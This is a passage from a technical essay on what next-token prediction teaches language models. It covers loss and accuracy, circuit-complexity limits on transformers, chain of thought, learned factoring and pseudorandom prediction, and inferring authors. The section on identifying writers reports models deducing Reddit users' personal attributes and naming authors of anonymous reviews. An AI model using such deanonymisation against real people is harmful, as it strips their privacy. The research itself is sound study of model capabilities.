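*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's average loss depends on its confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 70 percent accuracy and always gives its answer a probability of 0.7. Its average loss is 0.88 bits. A model that is right 80 percent of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.34 bits, so its perplexity is worse even though it is more accurate. The paper also proves that if a transformer can copy one very long string of bits with high confidence, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same average loss. This is possible because a single wrong bit makes the whole copy wrong but hardly changes an average over thousands of bits.

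However, there is good evidence that loss predicts ability when models differ widely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss mostly did equally well on tests. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on one curve relating loss to test performance. For its harder tests, though, the paper measured performance by the loss on the correct answer, so the curve related one kind of loss to another. The strong correlation that Huang and colleagues found is further evidence that loss predicts ability.

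The choice of text probably explains some of the disagreement. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.36 between loss on general web text and performance on reasoning tasks, while Huang and colleagues got their high correlations by matching the text to the test. We would expect this difference if reasoning affects only a small share of web tokens.

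### Whether general skills pay off early

Christiano objects to Yudkowsky that a model far from perfect play needn't have any of the abilities that perfect play requires. This is convincing for factoring, which accounts for only 0.000005 bits per token of the loss, so training puts almost no pressure on a model to learn it. Realistic models won't reach a loss low enough for such cases to matter.

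But a general skill may be worth the network capacity it uses long before that. Suppose that in each of 1,000 subjects, drawing a conclusion from two stated facts would save 1 bit on one token in a million. A routine that worked in only one subject would lower the average loss by 0.000001 bits per token, while one that worked in all of them would lower it by 0.001. If the general routine takes up much less of the network than 1,000 separate ones, and training can reach it in small steps, training should favor it.

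*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* implies that as the loss falls, a model improves at combinations of skills as well as at individual skills. It can't have been trained on most of these combinations, because there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four skills from 10,000, far more than the 10 trillion tokens in the training set above. This result depends on assumptions about how text mixes skills, but if they hold, ordinary reductions in loss bring some competence at unfamiliar tasks.

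Simpler methods could still achieve most of the reduction in loss. If familiar phrases and word associations already save 0.9 bits of the 1 bit that reasoning would save, learning the general routine saves only another 0.1 bits, and the model may not learn it until much later in training. This would also explain how GPT-2 could beat people at prediction while reasoning so poorly. The case that prediction requires general intelligence therefore depends mostly on common predictions that a model can't make from shallow cues, and much less on the hardest predictions on the web.

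## What a model can compute before it must answer

Some predictions take several steps of reasoning, each depending on the last. A language model has to do all these steps in a single forward pass unless the text contains them. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precise limits on what a model can compute in one pass, whatever its parameters. Training may also fail to find parameters that would work. In experiments on factoring and pseudorandom numbers, models sometimes learned a real algorithm and sometimes did little better than guessing.

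### Transformers as shallow circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that without intermediate text, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if it can be solved by threshold circuits, one for each input length, that all stay within some fixed number of layers. Circuits for longer inputs can have more gates, but the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length (polynomially). Each gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the total with a limit. For example, a gate with the rule "at most 3" outputs 0 for the input 110011, which contains four ones.

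The proof assumes that numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision when the text has n tokens. This is enough to record a position in the text but too little to store a long text in one vector, so the network has to spread the work over many positions in parallel. Earlier proofs that transformers could run any computer program assumed infinite precision. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits per number, which is an even tighter limit for very long texts.

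In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain why circuits suit this problem better than the older Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of grammar or machine needed to recognize them. Those machines read a string one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions together in a few stages. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that small choices in the formal model, such as how attention weighs different positions, can change the results significantly.

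TC0 contains the problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in constant time. Merrill and Sabharwal think transformers have these limits because their computations run in parallel, which is also what lets them train on enormous amounts of text. Any equally parallel architecture, they argue, will probably have similar limits. They also constructed a transformer that can carry out any TC0 circuit described in its input, so a single set of parameters can follow many different instructions despite these limits.

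Problems that probably lie outside TC0 include solving systems of linear equations, finding out whether a network of one-way streets connects two places, and deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. This is unproven because nobody has shown that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies the problem of inferring which concepts a student has mastered from a deep tree of prerequisites. A proof that some version of this problem lies outside TC0 would immediately establish a limit on transformers, but the question is still open for general TC0 circuits.

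The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs. Suppose a story describes five people swapping seats repeatedly, and the next word depends on where one of them ends up. Following the swaps in order takes as many steps as there are swaps. A faster method combines consecutive swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which handles 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the story, and complexity theorists conjecture that no method works in a fixed number of layers for every length. But a model with dozens of layers might handle any such story that a person is likely to write.

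### Multiplying and factoring in one pass

Multiplication and division are both in TC0, although no one proved until 2001 that a simple program can construct such circuits for division. Multiplying two 512-bit numbers by the school method gives 512 rows to add. Adding them one after another would need a deep circuit, but threshold gates can count the ones in every column at the same time. These counts, written in binary, form only 10 new rows. Three more rounds of counting reduce the 10 rows to 2, which a circuit can add in a few layers by computing all the carries at once. More elaborate circuits can multiply numbers of any length in the same fixed number of layers.

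A transformer could therefore, in principle, predict the product on a page that prints two primes first. If the page prints the product first, predicting the primes requires factoring. Suppose someone had a recipe for building a transformer for each input length that factors products of two primes in one pass, with the network's size and the time to build it growing only polynomially with the length. An ordinary computer could then build and run the network in polynomial time. This would be a fast factoring method, which nobody has found.

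According to O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, most researchers believe that factoring lies outside P, and the largest number of the kind used in encryption that anyone has publicly factored has 896 bits. The fastest known method for ordinary computers, the general number field sieve, takes roughly

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

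steps to factor a number N. If N has 1,024 bits, this comes to about 10^26, leaving out the smaller terms in the formula.

If factoring is as hard as it seems, no transformer of practical size can remove the extra loss in one pass when the primes in Yudkowsky's factoring example are large. The no-ceiling claim still holds, but lowering the loss further would require a computation the architecture cannot perform. For small numbers, the theory does not rule out removing the extra loss, because a large enough network could store the answers.

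### What training can find

Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, is a standard example of a task that a network can represent but may not learn. Threshold circuits can compute it easily. One layer of gates checks whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. The number of 1s is odd if, for some odd number k, the string has at least k of them but not at least k + 1.

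Whether a transformer can do the same depends on how one models attention. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) cites a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that transformers of fixed depth can't recognize parity. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that Hahn studied hard attention, which uses only the position with the highest score. An attention head that averages over all positions can measure the share of ones in the string. If the share is 0.35 in a string of 20 bits, the string has 7 ones, and later layers can determine that 7 is odd.

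Learning parity from examples is harder, because a partial solution doesn't improve the predictions. Suppose the 20 bits are random and a network keeps track of only 19 of them. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network can do no better than give each answer a 50 percent chance. Its loss is one bit, the same as if it had ignored the string. Gradient descent works by making small changes that lower the loss, and here there are almost none.

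The problem gets worse if only some of the bits matter and the network has to learn which. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100, and the networks that Michaud and colleagues trained found the right three for their subtasks. But there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50. For random strings, the average gradient is nearly the same whichever 50 matter, so it contains almost no information about which to use.

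A text that included the running parity after every bit would remove this difficulty. Each entry would depend only on the previous entry and the next bit, and a network could learn that rule from very few examples. The amount of intermediate work shown in a text therefore affects both what a model can compute and what it can learn.

### Algorithms learned from pseudorandom numbers

A linear congruential generator is one of the simplest ways to make numbers that look random. It produces each number from the one before by the rule

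x(t+1) = (a · x(t) + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by the modulus m. With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, it gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats.

This sequence contains simpler patterns. Odd and even numbers alternate. The remainders after division by 4 repeat every four places (1, 0, 3, 2), and the remainders after division by 8 repeat every eight. Someone predicting the ninth number can therefore look back eight places, copy the last three binary digits of the number there, and work out only the first digit. Partial solutions help with this task, unlike with parity, because each additional digit leaves fewer possible answers.

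In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences and tested them with values of a and c that they had not seen in training. When the modulus was always 2,048, one layer with one attention head was enough. As the model read further, its accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and each later power-of-two position, where another binary digit had completed a cycle. It attended mostly to the number that many positions back. When the researchers blocked attention to everything except that number, the model could still copy the low digits but could no longer predict the high ones.

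Two-layer models learned the task for fixed moduli up to 2^32, about 4 billion. The number of terms they needed before predicting perfectly grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many terms.

The task was harder when the test modulus was also new. Transformers then needed at least three layers, and accuracy fell sharply with fewer. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether shallower networks can't represent a solution or training fails to find one. A six-layer model handled unseen moduli up to 65,536, although the researchers counted 60 percent accuracy as success at this scale.

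They also examined how a smaller model handled an unfamiliar modulus. One attention head estimated the modulus from the largest numbers so far. Other heads sorted numbers by their remainders for different prime factors, and later layers combined this information to predict the digits. When the modulus was 2,352 (2^4 × 3 × 7^2), disabling the head for the factor 7 left the model unable to predict the corresponding digits, but had less effect on the digits for 2 and 3. The researchers also replaced the estimating head's output with its output for a modulus of 1,024. The model then often predicted numbers below 1,024, although the true modulus was 2,048.

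This learned procedure uses prime factors, but it isn't a way to factor large numbers. The primes were mostly small ones such as 2, 3 and 7, which divide many of the moduli in the training set. The experiment is better evidence that networks can acquire a general method just by predicting the next number, since their training included neither the formula nor any explanation of remainders. At first, they learned only to copy sequences short enough to repeat within their context. Later, and fairly suddenly, they began to predict sequences that didn't repeat.

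A follow-up paper, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025), used permuted congruential generators, which keep the number x(t) hidden and output a scrambled version of part of it. NumPy, a widely used library for scientific computing, uses one by default. For one common type, transformers predicted new sequences with over 90 percent accuracy after seeing about ½√m terms, which is 1,024 terms for the largest modulus tested, 2^22. For a simpler type with a modulus of 2^16, a model reached 95 percent accuracy by the 256th term even though the generator output only one bit of each hidden number.

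The models' training budget was enough for moduli below 2^20, but above that, the loss hardly changed with direct training. Tao and Barkeshli solved this by starting from a model trained on a smaller modulus and mixing in easier sequences, which made up about 1 percent of the data at first and none by the end. The architecture could evidently represent a good solution, since a network of the same design later learned one, but gradient descent couldn't find it within the budget without the easier examples.

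Li and Zeng (2025) prove in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* that a one-layer transformer can compute a linear congruential generator and that a 17-layer one with intermediate steps can compute the Mersenne Twister, a more complicated generator. They constructed the parameters themselves, so the proofs don't show that training would find them. They also trained a network to reproduce the Mersenne Twister. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training data, but that data contained at most 4,096 numbers, which the network was large enough to have memorized.

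None of these generators was designed for cryptography, so the results don't contradict the proof by Finzi and colleagues that cryptographic generators leave a predictor with almost nothing to learn. The results are also far from covering the generators in everyday use. NumPy's default generator has a modulus of 2^128, and if the square-root rule still held, a model would need about 9 × 10^18 terms to predict it. The networks also trained only on these sequences, up to about 5 billion tokens of them, whereas a language model's training data contains very few pages where this skill would improve prediction.

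### Neural networks that factor

Researchers have also trained networks directly on factoring, and the best results so far come from diffusion models. A diffusion model predicts all the bits of both factors at once, usually with many errors. The procedure then replaces some of the bits with noise or blanks and runs the network again, often thousands of times. Each run can correct earlier mistakes. A language model that predicts one token at a time produces the first token of a factor in a single pass and cannot revise it.

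In *Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization*, Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Bārzdiņš (2023) trained a network to factor numbers by repeatedly correcting a guess, because it couldn't learn to predict the factors directly. When the first guess for a 32-bit number was pure noise, the network predicted only the highest and lowest bits of each factor well. The lowest is always 1, because the factors are odd, and the highest follows from the size of the number. With repeated correction, a network of 5.8 million parameters factored some numbers of up to 56 bits. None of the primes in the test had appeared in training, so it had learned more than a list of primes. But the number of correction steps grew exponentially with the length of the number, and an ordinary factoring program needs about 0.03 seconds for a 56-bit number.

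O'Donoghue and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained much larger networks and claim to have extended the record to 68 bits. The table gives both groups' success rates without help from other algorithms. The lengths for O'Donoghue and colleagues are upper limits, since some of their factors were shorter.

| Study | Length of number | Steps | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds and colleagues | 32 bits | 8,192 | 98% |
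| Freivalds and colleagues | 40 bits | 16,384 | 31% |
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 30 bits | 16,384 | 87.6% |
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 40 bits | 16,384 | 8.3% |
| O'Donoghue and colleagues | 68 bits | 16,384 | 0% |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Freivalds and colleagues counted a success if the right factors appeared at any step, whereas O'Donoghue and colleagues checked only the final answer. Their test numbers were new, but the prime factors of those numbers also occurred in training. For 19-bit factors, a typical training run included each prime about 75,500 times. At 30 bits, trying every odd number up to 2^15 always finds the factors in at most 16,384 divisions, which is also the number of times the network ran.

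The 68-bit claim depends on a separate algorithm, Coppersmith's method, which uses the geometry of lattices (regular grids of points) to complete a factor quickly, given the first half of its bits. O'Donoghue and colleagues had a 12-billion-parameter model guess one pair of factors for each of 15,523 numbers, then applied Coppersmith's method to the guesses. This worked for one number, where the model had got the first 19 bits of the factor 11,544,704,351 right and 18 would have been enough. The test didn't use the beam search mentioned in the paper's title, a technique that extends several partial answers at once and discards any that can't multiply to the right number.

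One success is about what guessing would produce. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated that uniformly random guesses would succeed 0.24 times on average in that many attempts. Picking one factor at random from the possible range and dividing to get the other would succeed 0.62 times on average, so about 46 percent of such experiments would have at least one success.

The model did learn something about the leading bits. It matched at least the first 10 bits of a factor in 189 cases, compared with 61 expected from uniform guessing and 152 from picking one factor and dividing the product by it to get the other. Most of its advantage over uniform guessing came from knowing roughly how large the two factors must be. After the first few bits, each further bit was right only about half the time. The researchers acknowledge this and call the model's overall behavior "a kind of learned brute force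 search".

Smaller models did learn to factor short numbers, but each extra bit in the factors roughly doubled the training needed to reach the same loss. If that continued, going from 15-bit to 512-bit factors would multiply the training by 2^497. O'Donoghue and colleagues attribute this to the problem's lack of reusable parts. Changing one bit of a number changes its factors unpredictably, so practice on short numbers helps very little with longer ones. In language, a model can reuse the same words and rules across many sentences.

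The loss curves show that a model's loss can fall without the model learning the skill the task seems to require. In these experiments, the network is given some bits of the factors and has to fill in the rest. It can lower its loss to about 0.262 without factoring anything, by copying the given bits and doing simple arithmetic on their neighbors. Every model with a higher loss failed on all the test numbers, and success rates rose only below that level.

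*Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer* (Blake, 2023) describes a small network trained to judge whether the ratio of two primes lay between 2 and 3, given only their 426-bit product. The network was right 72 percent of the time. Blake hadn't expected it to do better than chance and asked others to repeat the experiment, since a programming error or a bias in his training data might explain the result.

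### Chains of facts

A language model needs serial reasoning much more often for sentences about ordinary facts. To complete "The mother of the author of *Frankenstein* was", it has to identify the author as Mary Shelley and then retrieve her mother's name, Mary Wollstonecraft. If no intermediate text names Shelley, the network has to finish the first lookup early enough for later layers to do the second. A network that stored facts about people's parents only in its early layers would fail, even though it contained both facts. If the text did name Shelley, the second lookup could start from the first layer again.

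A correct answer doesn't show that the model took both steps. The web has many pages about Shelley's family, so a model could associate *Frankenstein* directly with Wollstonecraft. A proper test needs pairs of facts that don't appear together on any page. Longer chains are also more informative, because the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to memorize.

Some early evidence fits the theory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites experiments in which GPT-4 did worse as the longest chain of dependent steps in a problem grew. It also cites experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed on problems modeled on the proofs about transformers. Le and colleagues write that, without intermediate text, transformers can't effectively do tasks that are easy to understand but require composing several steps. GPT-4 dates from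 2023, and newer models may manage longer chains in one pass. But the TC0 limit alone can't explain poor results on chains of a few steps, because it applies only to very long inputs. The network had room for the necessary internal steps, but training had probably not produced them.

### What writing out the steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a chain of thought adds to what a model can compute, depending on how many tokens the model can write before answering an input of length n.

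| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not one-way street networks |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the seat swaps |
| About n² | Whether a one-way street network connects two places |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

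The limits for smaller numbers of tokens assume, as most complexity theorists do, that certain complexity classes are different. The positive results require a small change to how the standard architecture rescales numbers between layers. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) summarizes a result that transformers with no limit on the number of tokens can compute anything a computer can, although the proof assumes unlimited precision.

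Le and colleagues proved that a model can always solve more problems if given enough additional steps. For any reasonable number of steps r ≥ n and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with r^(1+ε) steps but not with r. Unlike most theorems about transformers, this one doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture.

Its proof works by adding filler to the input. Suppose, for contradiction, that n^1.5 steps were never more useful than n steps. Take a problem that needs n² steps, which is a million steps for an input of 1,000 tokens. Pad the input with filler to 10,000 tokens. The million steps are now only the 1.5th power of the input's length, so by assumption 10,000 steps would be enough. The model can write the filler itself, which takes about 9,000 more steps. The whole procedure then takes fewer than 1,000^1.5 steps, or about 32,000, and by assumption n steps would do just as well. Repeating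 the argument would reduce n³ steps, n⁴ steps and so on to n. But earlier results connecting transformers to ordinary computers already imply that some problems solvable in n⁹ steps can't be solved in n. (The full proof allows for constant factors, which these round numbers leave out.)

Chain of thought does not make factoring easy. With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer can solve only problems in P, so if factoring lies outside P, the number of steps must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the number. A model could factor 3,233 by writing out sixteen divisions, but for a 1,024-bit number, even the best known method would need a text too long to produce in practice.

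### Whether the web teaches models to use the steps

These theorems concern models that write their own intermediate steps, but during training on web text, a model has only the steps that the page's author wrote down. Suppose one page has "17 × 24 = 408" and another has "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408". On the first page, the model must do the whole multiplication before it predicts the answer. On the second, it can do two smaller multiplications and an addition, each in a separate pass. Getting one of these steps right also lowers its loss, even if it can't yet do the others.

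Authors often leave such steps out, and those who show their working usually tidy it up. Someone who factors 3,233 by trial division will probably print only 53 and 61, not the fifteen divisions that failed. A published proof gives the steps in the order that best explains the result, which may be very different from the order in which the mathematician found them. A model may therefore be able to follow each step after seeing it but still have to guess, in one pass, the clever idea at the start.

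Log loss can discourage a model from writing out its working. When most pages of a certain kind give the answer right after the question, a model that assigns high probability to an explanation there will have a higher loss on them. A base model that has learned this pattern will tend to answer such questions immediately, even if it would do better by working through them first. It will write out the steps when the text looks like a textbook solution or a forum explanation, because authors include them there.

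The web still provides much of what a model needs to reason in steps. Worked solutions, program traces and proofs give it practice at individual steps and examples of how people arrange them. Pages with easy problems may also help it learn harder ones, as the smaller moduli did for Tao and Barkeshli's networks. But nothing in next-token training rewards a model for choosing intermediate text because it leads to a correct answer. To reward that, developers must let the model write its own steps and then score the result.

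## Inferring who is writing and what happened

Web text usually includes little information about its author, but the author affects what comes next. A retired chef and a bored teenager will finish a restaurant review differently, so a model that infers which of them is writing has a lower loss. A model that can infer an experiment's result can also better predict the paper that reports it. Next-token prediction therefore rewards inferences about people and events, even though the training program doesn't specify them.

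### Averaging over possible authors

Suppose any of several authors could have written a text. The best forecast of the next token y averages what each author a would write, weighted by how likely it is that a is the author:

P(y | text) = Σ P(a | text) · P(y | a, text)

The weights follow Bayes's rule:

P(a | text) ∝ P(a) · P(text | a)

An author gains weight when the text so far is something that author would be especially likely to write.

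Identifying one of 100,000 equally likely authors takes log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of evidence. If each token provides 0.1 bits on average, about 170 tokens are enough. At that rate, the true author is about 7 percent more likely than the average author to write a typical token, and the odds on the true author double every ten tokens. Real evidence builds up less evenly. Five uses of a favorite word provide less evidence than five independent clues, and telling apart two authors with similar habits takes many more tokens.

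Over a document of 1,000 tokens, a predictor that always used the average author's habits would lose 100 bits more than one that knew the author from the start. The weighted forecast loses at most 16.6 bits more than the predictor that knew the author, for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictor has a bounded loss. Inferring the author therefore saves at least 83 bits, or 0.083 bits per token. With half as much evidence per token, it would still save at least 0.033 bits per token. Both figures are far above the 0.001 bits for tracking who "she" refers to in the earlier example, so training should favor this skill early. A model may get most of the benefit from working out that the author is British, cooks for a living and is annoyed, without settling on one person.

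### One predictor, many characters

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has no byline and consists of ten statements that its one author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict what came next in 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98 percent of the time.

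That may be the best possible score, because an ideal reasoner would also get about 98 percent if each statement is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. It would be wrong only when an author who believes everything chose all five statements from the same set by chance, as one in 16 such authors would. Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, and 89 percent of the articles it then produced matched that type.

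*I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar in larger models. It proves that, under certain conditions, next-token training produces internal representations that approximate the log probabilities of hidden concepts behind the text. Logarithms suit this kind of inference because Bayes's rule combines evidence by multiplying, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

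Andreas claims that real language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations then affect what the models write. One of his examples is Radford's network trained on Amazon reviews. A single unit in it predicted whether a review's rating was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews by forcing that unit to an extreme value.

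Another example uses questions whose most common answer on the web is wrong. A model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58 percent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20 percent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model could evidently produce some correct answers but gave them only when the text suggested an author who would know them. It could have done this by associating professors with a certain kind of writing, without representing anyone's goals. Andreas himself says the experiments show only "narrow slices" of beliefs and intentions.

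The pseudonymous writer Janus took this view further and called such a model a simulator. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things those laws govern. On this account, the same model can continue a smuggler's plans or a police officer's without having either one's aims. It could in principle simulate a character with any goal and any level of skill up to its own limit. Janus also argued that pretraining does not train the model to favor text that is easy to predict, because the model's output never affects the text it sees next.

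One critic objected that calling the characters "simulacra" doesn't explain how the network produces their words. That is fair, but the account does matter in practice, because it implies that a model may do badly on a test because the text looks like the work of someone who would do badly. Scott Alexander applies the account to chatbots in *janus simulators*, where he describes ChatGPT as a simulator playing one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He found this more illuminating than his earlier view that human feedback had turned ChatGPT from a simulator into something that simply answers questions.

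Chess provides a cleaner test because players' strength can be measured. In 2024, Adam Karvonen trained language models on the moves of real games, written as text. He found that the models represented both the board and the players' skill, which helps predict moves because strong and weak players choose different ones. He then changed a model's internal activity in the direction associated with strong players, which raised its win rate by as much as 2.6 times. The gain was largest in games that began with random moves. Such games look like those of weak players, so the model had been continuing them with weak moves.

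### From a comment to a name

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured what models can infer about real people. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labeled eight attributes by hand, including age, income, occupation and place of birth. They then asked nine language models to infer the same attributes from the comments. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, and for about 95 percent of the labels the right answer was among a model's top three guesses. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this maneuver.

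The researchers checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found that they had memorized only a few common web addresses and quotations. But the correct answers were the researchers' own judgments, made with the help of forum names that the models didn't see and, for hard cases, web searches, so the accuracy measures agreement with careful human readers. Those readers rated about three-quarters of the labels in the dataset as 1 or 2 on a five-point scale of difficulty. More than a quarter of the labels were for sex, where a guess is fairly likely to be right. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that people can make the same inferences, only more slowly. The experiment shows that models can combine scattered clues about a writer, but not that they do it better than a person with enough time.

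Naming the writer is much harder. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without a list of candidates, web access or samples of anyone's writing. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Text | Correctly attributed |
|---|---|
| Anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference | 55% |
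| Peer reviews from *Nature* journals | 78% |
| Research papers on arXiv (at least one author named) | 46% |
| Comments by very active Reddit users | 69% |

The roughly 15,000 conference reviews had never been public, and the other texts appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorized any of them. The numbers are plausible given the arithmetic above. At 0.1 bits per token, a 200-token comment would provide 20 bits, enough to pick out one person in a million, and the topic narrows the candidates further.

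To identify an author, a model needs to have seen their other writing. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92 percent of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. More reasoning helped in borderline cases. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8 percent at low reasoning effort to 38 percent at maximum effort, but it hardly changed for very familiar users.

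The author may also be another language model. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight developers tested, the best models were right at most 35 percent of the time, and they usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained their models on the output of other developers' models. If so, those models also picked up the style of that output.

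### Recognizing authors by counting words

Counting common words can be enough to identify an author, without a language model or any grasp of what the text means. People disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of the *Federalist Papers*, essays from the 1780s in support of the US Constitution. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used words such as "upon", "by" and "to", and concluded that Madison had written all twelve.

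Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in five thousand. In a 2,000-word essay, we would expect six uses from Hamilton and 0.4 from Madison. If the uses were independent, the chance of finding none would be about 0.25 percent for Hamilton and 67 percent for Madison, so the word's absence would favor Madison by about 270 to 1, or 8 bits of evidence. Mosteller and Wallace applied Bayes's rule as an ideal predictor would, but their model of Hamilton was a short list of word frequencies.

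Language models can also identify authors without broad knowledge. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch, each on the books of one of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported Ruth Plumly Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, which originally appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. A network trained on only a few novels can hardly have a rich model of the novelist's mind, and much of what it learns is probably vocabulary and rhythm.

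The results on naming authors are therefore weak evidence that a model understands anyone. They do show that the weights in the average can be accurate, and the loss rewards that accuracy. In Yudkowsky's "mongo" example, by contrast, word frequencies wouldn't be enough, because a predictor would have to know what a particular person was about to invent.

### An author's next idea

As with the physics professor's answer, a new idea affects only a few tokens, while style affects nearly all of them. If knowing an author's habits saves 0.1 bits on each of an essay's 1,000 tokens, it saves 100 bits in total. If the author also chooses among eight equally likely arguments ten times, predicting every choice saves 3 bits each time, or 30 bits in total. A model could therefore get most of the savings without being able to predict what the author would argue next.

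Desai and colleagues have some evidence that a model can recognize whose prose it is reading without recognizing whose ideas they are. They included stories that people had written in their own words from a plot supplied by a language model, and asked models to judge separately where the prose and the ideas came from. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all recognized the prose as human every time, but they differed greatly on the ideas. Fable 5.2 recognized 98 percent of them as a machine's, Opus 5.5 only 64 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 30 percent. This evidence is limited because the percentages suggest a sample of only about 50 stories, and because telling human ideas from machine ideas is easier than telling one person's ideas from another's.

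A direct test would use essays published after a model's training. Researchers could write the author's next argument and several alternatives in the same neutral prose, then compare the probabilities the model assigns them with and without the author's name. If the name made the author's actual argument more probable, the model would have learned something about the author's views as well as their style. It might only be reproducing a position the author had taken before, so essays on subjects new to their authors would be the most informative.

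### Predicting what an experiment found

Experiments on scientific results come closer to such a test, because they can hold the style constant. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues paired each of 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that changed the result but kept the background and methods. They counted the version with the lower perplexity under each language model as that model's choice. The models chose the real result 81 percent of the time on average, while human neuroscientists given the same task were right 63 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

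The models might have seen the papers in training. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A memorized passage should be much easier for a model to predict than its compressibility suggests, and they found no sign of memorization. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that contained the results, so they had also been using the background and methods.

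Even so, choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting. Scientists write the background after they know the result, and they tend to mention the facts that lead up to it. A model could use these hints to choose correctly without being able to predict the result before the experiment. It would still be inferring events from text, and training on published papers rewards that.

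Studies that ask language models directly for forecasts have had mixed results. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the correlation was just as high for studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict which of two machine learning ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained for the task and had access to earlier papers was right 77 percent of the time, but OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, did no better than guessing. Survey answers are probably easier for a language model to predict because the web is full of people giving their opinions, while most failed research ideas are never published.

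### Circumstances that leave no trace in the text

No model, however good, can infer what the text gives no evidence of. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, argues that what people write depends on facts, intentions and physical circumstances that usually don't appear in the text. A language model can learn only the average over these circumstances, given the text. Corielli uses a small example to show how far this average can be from the truth in a particular case.

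A source produces zeros and ones either by alternating them strictly or by flipping a fair coin for each digit. In this case it is flipping a coin, but the digits so far happen to alternate, so an ideal predictor assigns a 90 percent probability to the source alternating strictly. It therefore assigns a 95 percent probability to the next digit continuing the pattern, although the true probability is 50 percent. Its expected loss on that digit is 2.2 bits instead of 1. More training wouldn't help, because the predictor already makes the best possible use of the text.

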